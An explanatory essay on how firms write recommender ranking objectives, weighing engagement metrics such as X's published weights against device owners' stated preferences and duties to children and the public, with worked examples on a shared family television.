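# Device owners' stated preferences and the firm's duties in recommender ranking objectives

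## The ranking objective, the owner and the firm

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and orders them for a particular person. Recommenders fill social media feeds, shop pages, music apps and the home screen of a modern television, which shows programmes and apps when somebody turns the set on. The firm that builds the system decides what counts as a good order by choosing a ranking objective, the quantity that the software maximises when it orders the items. Expected viewing time is a common choice.

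Suppose a family shares a television. The parent who bought it, set up the account and gives it instructions is the owner. The owner has asked for less true crime and more documentaries. A ten-year-old also watches it. The firm wants everybody to keep watching, but it also has duties to the family and to the wider public, such as keeping dangerous stunts away from children. Can the firm write one ranking objective that honours both the owner's requests and its own duties?

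Firms already have to settle this in software, at a large scale. In May 2026 Roku, an American company that sells televisions and streaming sticks and runs the software on them, announced a new home screen that would soon reach more than 100 million households. The screen has billions of possible versions, and the company says its models pick the best one for each viewer every time the set comes on. Which version is best depends on the objective. The row of top picks draws on the viewer's watch history and on what is trending, according to MacRumors' *Roku Unveils Redesigned Home Screen* (2026), and a large advertisement now stays on the right of the screen. Owners have some direct control because they can add or remove apps in the section that collects the ones they use most.

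### From a catalogue to a screen

A recommender cannot evaluate every title closely each time somebody turns on the device, so it works in stages, starting with quick, rough ones and moving to slower, more careful ones. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) sets out four stages, following an earlier description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray.

Moderation comes first: software removes or flags whatever breaks the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, to 500 or so that the person might plausibly like. One way to do this is to give every person and every item a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that people end up close to the items that suit them. The candidate set for a user *u* is then

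*C*(*u*) = { *i* ∈ *I* : sim(*f*ᵤ, *f*ᵢ) ≥ *τ* }

The software keeps every item *i* in the catalogue *I* whose embedding *f*ᵢ is similar enough to the user's embedding *f*ᵤ, with *τ* as the similarity threshold. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this stage puts recall ahead of precision. The stage should catch the relevant items even if it lets in some irrelevant ones, because later stages can deal with those.

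Next, in the ranking stage, a heavier model predicts what the person would do with each candidate, such as click on it or watch it for forty minutes. The software uses these predictions to compute a single ranking score for each item, specific to that person at that moment, often by taking a weighted sum of several predictions.

Re-ranking considers the items together. If the best-scoring programmes all come from one producer, the software may spread them out. Firms also add other goals at this stage, and *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among them. The result is the slate, the ordered set of items that the person sees. Some firms set hard constraints on it. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a shopping recommender in full commercial use, requires every slate to satisfy the business's constraints, and warns that a model that simply generates a slate item by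 item does not guarantee this.

A few firms now combine these stages in one model. Lipkina (2026) reports in *Gryphon-v2* that a single model at Yandex Music replaced a pipeline with more than 15 candidate generators and two rounds of ranking, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41%. Staged systems are still more common, and there is some evidence that separate stages help. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) cites an online test of OneRec, the system that pioneered the single-model approach. Showing the model's own top results did no better than the old pipeline (time in the app rose by 0.01%). When the model produced 512 candidates and a separate model chose among them, time in the app rose by 0.54%.

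On the family's television, the firm can act on the owner's wishes or its own duties at any of these stages. It can remove stunt videos before scoring, lower their scores, or take them out of the finished slate. If candidate generation misses a documentary, the documentary will not reach the screen, however well it would have scored.

### Engagement, preferences and duties

Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and it is the main input to most recommenders. Social media systems also use age, location and who follows whom, but Brown describes a person's behavioural history as the most heavily weighted factor.

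The software infers a revealed preference from engagement, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want, whether in a setting, a survey, a button press or their own words. The two often agree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing in the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, says he likes recommendation algorithms and is glad when one finds him a new book on behavioural economics. He doesn't want to see anything about hockey or Jell-O, and with personalization he doesn't have to.

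They can also diverge. In the same article the education researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old whose feed had filled up with posts about school proms and who wanted to see something else. Her preference was clear, but she stated it to a researcher, so no recommender could record it. The owner of the family's television has at least put the request where the firm can read it, but the request still conflicts with the viewing record, because the owner asks for less true crime and then watches it.

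Brown explains cases like this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people have spontaneously, and second-order desires, which are desires about those desires that people endorse on reflection. Somebody can want another episode and also want to be someone who watches fewer. Brown thinks a system that relies mainly on behaviour will tend to frustrate second-order desires. That seems right about the owner if the request came from reflection. But it might equally have come from a single evening with a bad series, and the firm cannot tell which from the setting "less true crime" alone.

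A duty is something the firm must do, or must not do, whether or not it raises engagement and whether or not the owner asked for it. *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) distinguishes two ways a recommender can affect people for the worse. It can lower their utility, as when a poor recommendation wastes an evening, or it can violate their rights, which need not involve a loss that utility measures. Either effect can be immediate or take the form of a risk. The paper adds that exposing a person to a risk can wrong them even if nothing bad follows, much as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who happens to recover. By that reasoning, the firm may fail the ten-year-old by showing a dangerous stunt, even if the child doesn't copy it.

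### Who has a stake in the screen

The owner is the person who owns the device or the account and gives it instructions. Recommenders handle the device's other users badly. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) points out that most systems assume one person per account, and gives a family's smart TV account as a typical exception. Such an account combines the parent's and the child's viewing in one history, so a prediction for "the viewer" is a prediction for a blend of two people.

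The public also has a stake, since what households watch affects people who don't use the set. Milano and colleagues found that existing work on the ethics of recommenders mostly takes the point of view of the person receiving the recommendation and leaves everyone else out. Programme makers are among those left out, although a broadcaster's audience now depends partly on where someone else's software places its programmes.

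From here on, "the firm" means whichever company sets the ranking objective. It may be a device maker, a platform (the company that runs the software through which people find programmes) or both. The *List of regulated television selection services* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, names fifteen services and the company that provides each. Samsung and LG provide the software on their own sets, and both license it to smaller brands, according to SlashGear's *Samsung Vs LG*. Google provides Google TV, which runs on other companies' televisions. The listed provider for certain Sony televisions is YouView TV, so a television's brand does not always identify the company that arranges what appears on the screen.

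Roku designs and sells its own televisions, licenses its software to 45 other brands and runs its own channel. Its *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports revenue of $592 million from devices, at a gross loss of $82 million, and $4.1 billion from the platform, mainly from advertising and the distribution of streaming services. In the letter, Roku promised investors that changes to the home screen would deepen engagement and increase platform monetization. A company in that position earns its profit after the sale, from how people use the device, so it has a strong interest in what the ranking objective rewards.

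The interest grew in November 2026, when Fox completed its $22 billion purchase of Roku, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fox now owns Roku after $22 billion deal closes ahead of schedule* (2026). The platform's owner now also owns news and sports channels that compete for space on it. ChannelNews' *Fox Completes A$32 Billion Roku Takeover Ahead Of Schedule* reports that Fox's commitments to the US Justice Department during the review included not favouring its own programming in search results and continuing to let users rearrange their apps. PYMNTS's *Newsmax Sues to Block Fox-Roku Integration After $22 Billion Deal* reports that Newsmax, a rival news broadcaster, still sued, arguing that the merger threatens competitors' ability to reach viewers, whereas the department had concluded that competition from other streaming services would probably prevent serious harm.

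### Five programmes

In an invented example of this conflict, a family's television ranks five programmes one evening. For each programme, the software predicts how many minutes the household will watch and has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the owner's stated preferences. The owner has asked for less true crime and more documentaries, and also likes stunt videos.

| Programme | Predicted viewing minutes | Fit to what the owner has said (0 to 1) |
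|---|---|---|
| Stunt videos | 60 | 0.8 |
| True crime | 48 | 0.1 |
| Sitcom | 36 | 0.5 |
| Documentary | 30 | 0.9 |
| Public-service news | 12 | 0.4 |

In the example, the firm has a duty to keep dangerous stunts from children and a duty to show public-service news among the first three items. The news duty is similar to but simpler than a British rule that requires the most-used television platforms to make public service content available and prominent. Ofcom's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms* (2026) describes this rule.

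If the firm ranks by minutes alone, the order is stunts, true crime, sitcom, documentary, news. True crime, which the owner wanted less of, comes second, and documentary, which they wanted more of, comes fourth. If the firm ranks by fit alone, the order is documentary, stunts, sitcom, news, true crime, which is much closer to the request. With either order, the firm breaks both duties, at least while the child is watching, because news is fourth or fifth and stunts are first or second.

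Many slates satisfy the firm's duties. Five programmes allow 120 different orders, and 72 of them have news in one of the first three places. If the child is watching and the stunt programme has to be removed, the remaining four allow 24 orders, of which 18 meet the news rule. The difficulty is getting the software to choose one of the permitted orders every time, and one that the owner would want.

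The owner does like stunt videos, as the fit of 0.8 shows. But the figure of 60 minutes for them comes from the household's shared history, so part of it may well be the child's viewing. If so, stunts rank at the top partly because of the behaviour of the person the duty protects.

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about whether a recommender can serve its owner and also meet the firm's duties may be disagreeing about any of three questions. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a firm could write a formula that perfectly expresses a restriction it should not have imposed.

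To express both demands in one score, the firm needs a formula that combines minutes, fit and duties into a single number, so that the slate with the highest number gives the owner what they asked for and breaks no duty. The formula has to work for more than the five rows above, including on the night when a new true-crime series comes out and its predicted minutes double to 96.

Studying the formula can't settle whether a system trained on that score will meet them, because the software has to fill in even a perfect formula with estimates. The documentary's 30 minutes is a guess from past behaviour, its fit of 0.9 is an interpretation of a short request, and the television may not be able to identify who is watching. Someone has to check what the television actually shows to the parent and to the child.

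One objection to the firm overriding the owner is that the owner is an adult who paid for the television and said what they wanted from it. Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and a firm that sets aside a considered request could at least be accused of it. But Milano and colleagues worry that leaving everything to user controls shifts responsibility onto people who may be unable to manage it, and the ten-year-old has no controls to manage. A firm that profits from viewing time, or owns a news channel, could also present a commercial choice as a duty. The two duties in the example affect the owner differently. Hiding stunts protects the child, so the reason for it weakens at eleven at night, when the child is asleep and the owner is watching alone. The news rule still applies at that hour, although the owner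 never asked for news.

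## How an engagement objective is written

Ranking the family's five programmes by predicted viewing minutes is the simplest kind of engagement objective, because it counts only one kind of behaviour. Most recommenders predict several kinds and add them up. The standard formula for the ranking score of an item *i* for a person *u* is

*score*(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ · *p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂ · *p*₂(*u*, *i*) + … + *w*ₙ · *p*ₙ(*u*, *i*)

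Each *p* is a prediction about one action, such as the probability that this person will like the item or the number of minutes they will spend on it. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that action counts. A machine-learning model makes the predictions, and the firm's staff choose the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten would leave the ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

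The model learns to predict from the firm's own logs, which record what the person did after the software showed them each item. During training, the model predicts that outcome from the person's history and the item's characteristics, and the training software adjusts the model to reduce the error. After enough examples, the model can make a fair guess about what a person will do when shown an item they have never seen.

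Brown gives a simplified formula, again from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4. The same formula subtracts 6 times the probability that the item comes from a fake account, 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. These negative terms are estimates of what the item is like, not of how the person would respond to it. So what people call an engagement score often already includes some of the firm's own judgments about quality.

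### The weights X has published

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X may not be typical, but it is the only case where outsiders can read real weights.

Twitter first released code in March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, notes that the release left out key parameters and model weights. Some weights came out that spring. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a developer's analysis, lists 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. The software vendor PostEverywhere, citing a Twitter document from April 2023, also lists negative weights of −74 for feedback such as "show less often" and −369 for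 a report.

In May 2026, X (2026) described its current system, in which a single model uses a person's history of likes, replies and shares to predict fifteen actions for each post. The description included the formula but not the weights. X published the weights in August, along with much more of its code. Social Media Today lists the main weights, based on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which goes through the same code, adds the weight on viewing time.

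| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| "Not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. Some people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that reports are far rarer than likes, so the predicted probability of a report is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order.

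In an invented example, X is ranking a friend's holiday photo against a stranger's angry political post. The model predicts a 20% chance that the viewer will like the photo and a 1% chance of a reply, so the photo scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. For the political post, it predicts a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report, for a score of 0.01 + 0.25 − 0.047 = 0.213. X then multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which lowers the political post's score to 0.16. It still ranks above the photo, although the viewer is ten times as likely to like the photo. If the chance of a report doubled to 0.04%, the political post's score would fall to 0.125 and it would rank below the photo.

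The weights also change often. Mick, a user who reads every release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X's penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by early December 2026. The weight on a like rose proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a "not interested" offset about 79 likes, down from about 86.

Viewing time has a small weight in the table, but its inclusion is a change. In 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that Twitter did not appear to predict whether somebody would pause on a post, and approved of this because people pause on trashy content they would never choose to share. At a weight of 0.004 per second, two minutes of predicted viewing now adds about as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. A television gets much less feedback than a social network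 because viewers rarely reply to programs, so viewing time will tend to dominate its score.

### How a firm chooses the weights

The formula itself doesn't determine whether a reply should count for 5 or 13.5. Firms usually choose such weights through controlled experiments, in which they randomly assign people to the old formula or a new one, run both for a few weeks and compare the results. The online test of OneRec was one such experiment. X's code contains a mechanism that could support these tests. It sorts each pairing of a post and a viewer into one of 100 stable groups so that staff can withhold a chosen percentage of the pairings. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that this percentage was set to zero by default.

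To read an experiment, the firm needs a target. Time spent is one candidate. Another is retention, the share of people who are still using the product after, say, a month. Firms also set guardrail metrics, measures that must not get worse by more than a stated amount, such as complaints or cancellations. If a new formula fails a guardrail, the firm can block the launch even though the target improved. The firm is then solving a second problem on top of the ranking:

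choose the weights *w* that maximise *T*(*w*), subject to *G*ₖ(*w*) ≥ *g*ₖ for every guardrail *k*

Here *T*(*w*) is the target measured when the product runs with weights *w*, *G*ₖ(*w*) is a guardrail measure, and *g*ₖ is the lowest value of that measure the firm will accept.

Suppose the television's engineers propose multiplying every documentary's score by 1.7. On the family's set, the documentary's score rises from 30 to 51, passing true crime at 48. Across all the households in the experiment, viewing time falls by 1%, and the share of households still using the home screen after a month rises by 0.3 percentage points. A firm that never allows viewing time to fall will reject the change, while one that aims for retention and tolerates a 2% fall in viewing time will launch it. The two firms could start with the same formula and describe it accurately to the public, but within a year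 their televisions would rank shows differently. The effective objective therefore includes the firm's rules for launching changes as well as the formula.

An engagement objective also includes the changes the firm makes after computing the weighted sum. X reduces the score of an author's second post in a feed to 62.5% of its original value and the third post's score to about 44%. It sometimes lifts a little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place to find out whether people like it. After ranking, the ad-placement software can reorder ordinary posts so that ads sit next to suitable ones.

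Staff also change weights because they dislike the formula's results. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", because people reply to posts that make them angry. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him describing the fix as a "15x boost" to that prediction for friends' posts. In the code, the boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which quadruples the weight. With this boost, the holiday photo in the example above would score 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and easily beat the political post. Bier says ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, though Engadget's reporter had not noticed any improvement.

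People who write posts also respond to the weights. When a reply counts as much as ten likes, they benefit from writing posts designed to attract replies. Mick reports that X introduced labels for such posts in November 2026 and that, according to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

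### Fifteen other things a firm may want

Engagement is only one reason a firm might put an item at the top. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) sort these reasons into a benchmark and fifteen other objectives. The benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the choice would recommend. Any of the other fifteen may lead a platform to depart from it systematically. The examples in the last column apply Franck and Peitz's groups to the family's television.

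| Group | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetization; own-offer monetization; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning | A studio pays to have its film in the top row |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway | The screen favours a series that will bring the household back tomorrow |
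| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety | The screen puts public-service news among the first three items |

Engagement is one of fifteen items here, and Franck and Peitz class it as a way of creating future value. A firm that earns money from advertising wants viewing time for the sake of the ads, and it may give up some of it when a sponsor pays enough.

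The list also includes objectives that most people would approve of. A firm departs from independent advice when it hides dangerous stunts from a child for safety, or promotes public-service news in the public interest. So a departure alone doesn't show that the firm has done something wrong. The reason matters, and it is often hard to establish. Franck and Peitz note that users often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because somebody paid or because the platform is favouring its own products. If Roku moved a Fox news programme up two places on its home screen, the move might serve own-offer monetization, ideological influence or the public interest, and viewers could not tell which from the screen.

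### Why a measurable proxy can under-deliver

A firm that wants only to give people what they value might maximise engagement as the closest thing it can measure. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this situation mathematically and finds that people can lose a great deal of value.

In each round of the model, a platform shows a person two items, and the person takes whichever they value most or takes neither. Items are either popular or niche. Everybody gets the same base value from a popular item, for example 1. A small fraction *p* of people are fans of a niche item and get a value of (1 − *p*)/*p* from it, while everybody else gets −1, so the average across all people is zero. If 1% of people are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Taking neither item has a base value of zero, and the value of every option also varies randomly.

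Engagement is the probability that the person takes one of the two items. Utility is the expected value of the best option open to them. When the two items have base values *V*₁ and *V*₂, standard results for this kind of choice give

engagement = (exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂) / (1 + exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂)

utility = ln(1 + exp *V*₁ + exp *V*₂)

With two popular items, engagement is 84% and utility is 1.86. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, people who aren't fans engage 76% of the time and their utility drops to 1.41. Fans engage nearly 100% of the time and their utility rises to about 99. If 1% of people are fans, the mixed pair has lower average engagement (76%) but higher average utility (2.38) than the popular pair. The two measures rank the pairs differently because a fan who adores an item can still take it only once, so adoring an item raises engagement barely more than finding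 it acceptable does.

Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item, so it never learns who the fans are. They compare this with a policy that begins with one item of each type and switches to two popular items once a person's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. This policy identifies most people who aren't fans in the first round or two, so the experiment loses little engagement. If the platform counts only the current round, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If it also counts future rounds, each 1% less than the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%.

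The 53% figure comes from a limiting case in which fans become ever rarer and more enthusiastic, so a firm would be unwise to expect it from its own product. Practically all of the gain goes to those fans, and everyone else is slightly worse off because they get a few recommendations they don't want. In simulations where the platform didn't know the distribution of tastes in advance, a similar policy still raised utility a lot while reducing engagement only a little, but the two goals conflicted only when strong enthusiasm for niche items was rare enough. The model also leaves out people whose preferences change or conflict. It assumes everyone always picks what is best for them, so it can't describe an owner who asks for less true crime and then watches it.

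That last assumption makes the result more striking, though, because engagement fails as an objective here even when no one makes a choice they regret. The mixed policy learns only from people's choices, which any platform already has data on, and never measures utility. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) takes a related approach to real data. The designer states what counts as value, and the system estimates that hidden value from behaviour and optimises the estimate. Milli, Belli and Hardt implemented this on Twitter with millions of users. With either approach, a firm can keep its engagement data and stop treating engagement as the goal.

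### The five programmes by viewing time alone

The television's engagement objective gives predicted minutes a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so it ranks stunt videos first, followed by true crime, sitcom, documentary and news.

There is a reasonable case for ranking by engagement. The owner made one short request, but the television collects viewing data every evening with no effort from the household. Ziv Epstein, who studies social media feeds, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. The data can also reveal tastes that nobody thought to mention, such as a liking for sitcoms. Viewing time also brings in advertising revenue, and a company like Roku, which sells its devices at a loss, depends on that revenue to keep them cheap. An objective that ignored engagement entirely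 might mostly recommend worthwhile programmes that no one watches.

The behaviour that is easiest to predict may be a poor guide to what people want. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent from person to person than considered choices, so a model trained to predict behaviour mostly learns about the reactions. Epstein's study of X offers some evidence. The researchers surveyed 715 users on a standard list of 19 values and compared posts from accounts they followed with posts in the feed that X's algorithm chose. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Engadget reports that Epstein told 404 Media the algorithm weights replies much more heavily than likes, although replies make up under 7% of interactions.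 The size of the effect may not carry over to X today, which has changed the reply weight since the study, or to a television that counts minutes and has no replies to overvalue.

Lerman's other objection, that a recommender influences the behaviour it later learns from, does apply to the television. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, the winners differed between identical runs, and a song's quality was a poor predictor of its success. The family's television ranks stunt videos first because the household has watched a lot of them, and the household will watch more partly because of that ranking. Some of the 60 minutes the software predicts for them may therefore reflect their position more than anyone's taste.

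More accurate predictions would not solve the owner's problem with true crime. Even if the forecast of 48 minutes were exactly right, the programme would still rank second, because the formula has no term for what the owner asked for.

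## Finding out what the owner wants

To add a term for the owner's request to the ranking objective, the firm has to find out what the owner wants. The obvious way is to ask, but the answer may be unclear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on two separate scales, inferred to explicit and ambiguous to clear, so a signal can be explicit and still ambiguous.

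### Five ways to ask

| Way of asking | What the firm learns | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Setting, such as "hide true crime" | A standing rule for every programme | Finding the menu |
| Topic list | Broad areas of interest | A minute or so of ticking boxes |
| "Not interested" button | A dislike of something about one programme | One press, repeated for each programme |
| Item survey | A rating of one programme, on a question the firm picked | A few seconds and an interruption |
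| Free text | The wish in the owner's own terms, with any exceptions | Writing a sentence, possibly with a remote control |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. Most of the platforms said that only a few percent of their users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. A setting that nobody has changed is also poor evidence of a preference, because it can reflect the firm's choice of default more than the user's wishes. According to an internal Meta document quoted in the paper, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn hiding on, but 35% kept it hidden when hiding was the default.

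Topic lists capture the general direction of a person's interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the topics that 698 users of a news app had selected with what they clicked on during the first half of 2026. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was on their list. But when Park shuffled the lists between users at random, the figure was still 62%, so popular categories accounted for much of the match. Park also compared each list with the person's three most-clicked categories. The number of categories in both, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.23. Someone who lists three topics, only one of which is among their top three, scores 0.2. This doesn't prove the lists wrong, since clicks don't directly measure what people want either, and about 65% of the clicks came through headline sections, where the day's news may matter more than a reader's interests.

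People rarely press negative buttons, but the presses they do make are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which negative reactions had about 0.5% of the use of positive ones. When Facebook nevertheless added a prediction of dislikes to its ranking, answers to a survey about whether posts were worth people's time improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. The weakness of the button is that it records no reason. An owner who presses it under a true-crime series may dislike the genre or the presenter, or may have seen the series already. (Whether pressing it changes anything on the screen is a separate matter, which takes an audit to settle.)

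Item surveys reach people who never touch a control, because the firm picks whom to ask at random. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta's older rules guessed those interests from behaviour, and viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches the rules picked. A model trained on the survey answers raised that figure to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

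Nobody can rate every video, so the model predicts what people would have answered, and the ranking uses those predictions. Most of what such a system treats as stated preferences are therefore predicted. These predictions can be weak. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers.

The choice of question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three questions about recommended videos, each with between 59,000 and 76,000 responses from 18 countries. The questions asked whether the video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about time, so the questions overlap but measure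 different things. Answers about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day, and the researchers built that question into a ranking system. This is sensible for a firm that wants retention, but it means the firm chooses which of the owner's opinions to collect based on its own target. Cunningham and colleagues note that a firm can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

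Free text lets owners state preferences that don't fit the firm's categories. An owner can write "less true crime, except on Fridays, and nothing about missing children", which no topic list allows for. Workshop participants thought generative AI could make such requests usable, but doubted that people who won't press a button would write full sentences. The software also has to interpret what owners write. "Less true crime" could mean one programme a week or none, for a month or for good.

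### Two selves on one sofa

An owner who asks for less true crime and then watches it seems to give the firm conflicting evidence about what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In the model, a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can still make them worse off, because it assumes that people want whatever they consume.

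The model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Three quantities describe the content:

- *p*, its moreishness, is the chance that an item holds the impulsive self. When it does, the person goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- *q*, its span, is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has something to gain from another.
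- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still gaining. The person gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is glad to be watching. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W* after subtracting the value of the time. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the person can leave only when an item fails to hold the impulsive self. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives

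expected items watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to start a session. It can foresee the second phase, and the person stays away if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose the owner's television offers short episodes with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.75, so the owner really wants about four of them. The firm then changes its selection, altering only how moreish the episodes are.

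| Moreishness *p* | Episodes watched | Net benefit to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a session would be worth −5) |

When moreishness rises from 0.5 to 0.75, viewing rises by 40% and the owner loses two-thirds of the benefit. A firm that judges the change by viewing time will launch it and then raise moreishness further. At 0.8, viewing reaches its maximum and the owner gets no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies, because the firm can keep increasing viewing until the owner is about to quit. Just beyond that point the owner stops watching entirely, and the firm doesn't know why, because it had only seen viewing rise.

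The firm could also have reached seven episodes by finding better programmes. If moreishness stays at 0.5 and the span rises from 0.75 to 5/6, the owner wants six episodes and watches seven, and the net benefit rises from 3 to 5. In the firm's logs, this looks the same as the earlier rise from five episodes to seven, which lowered the owner's net benefit by 2.

Moreish programmes aren't always bad for people, because a gripping programme may also be a better one. If the value of an episode in the example rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, the owner's benefit rises from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. The firm would therefore serve the owner badly by removing everything gripping. It would need to know where the benefit peaks, which it can't tell from the length of a session.

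The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Somebody who enjoys true crime after a hard day at work might reasonably object.

### Asking people about their own feeds

If people are divided in this way, a feed ranked by engagement should contain things its readers say they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. The 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, then showed people both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

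Overall, people liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). People's behaviour was therefore a tolerable guide to what they said they wanted in general, but a bad one in politics, where people respond to provocation.

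The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference. For each person, they scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement ranking, this feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and people had reported feeling happier after reading its tweets.

Ranking by stated preferences also made the feed more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The feed became more pleasant partly because it was more one-sided, which could harm the public even if every reader was satisfied. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour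 of those without hostility, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side, without making the feed worse by the reader's own ratings. The change could affect many tweets because a scale with only three answers produces many ties.

Nobody used the simulated feed. It had only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so it could hardly have offered many civil tweets from opponents. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might do better.

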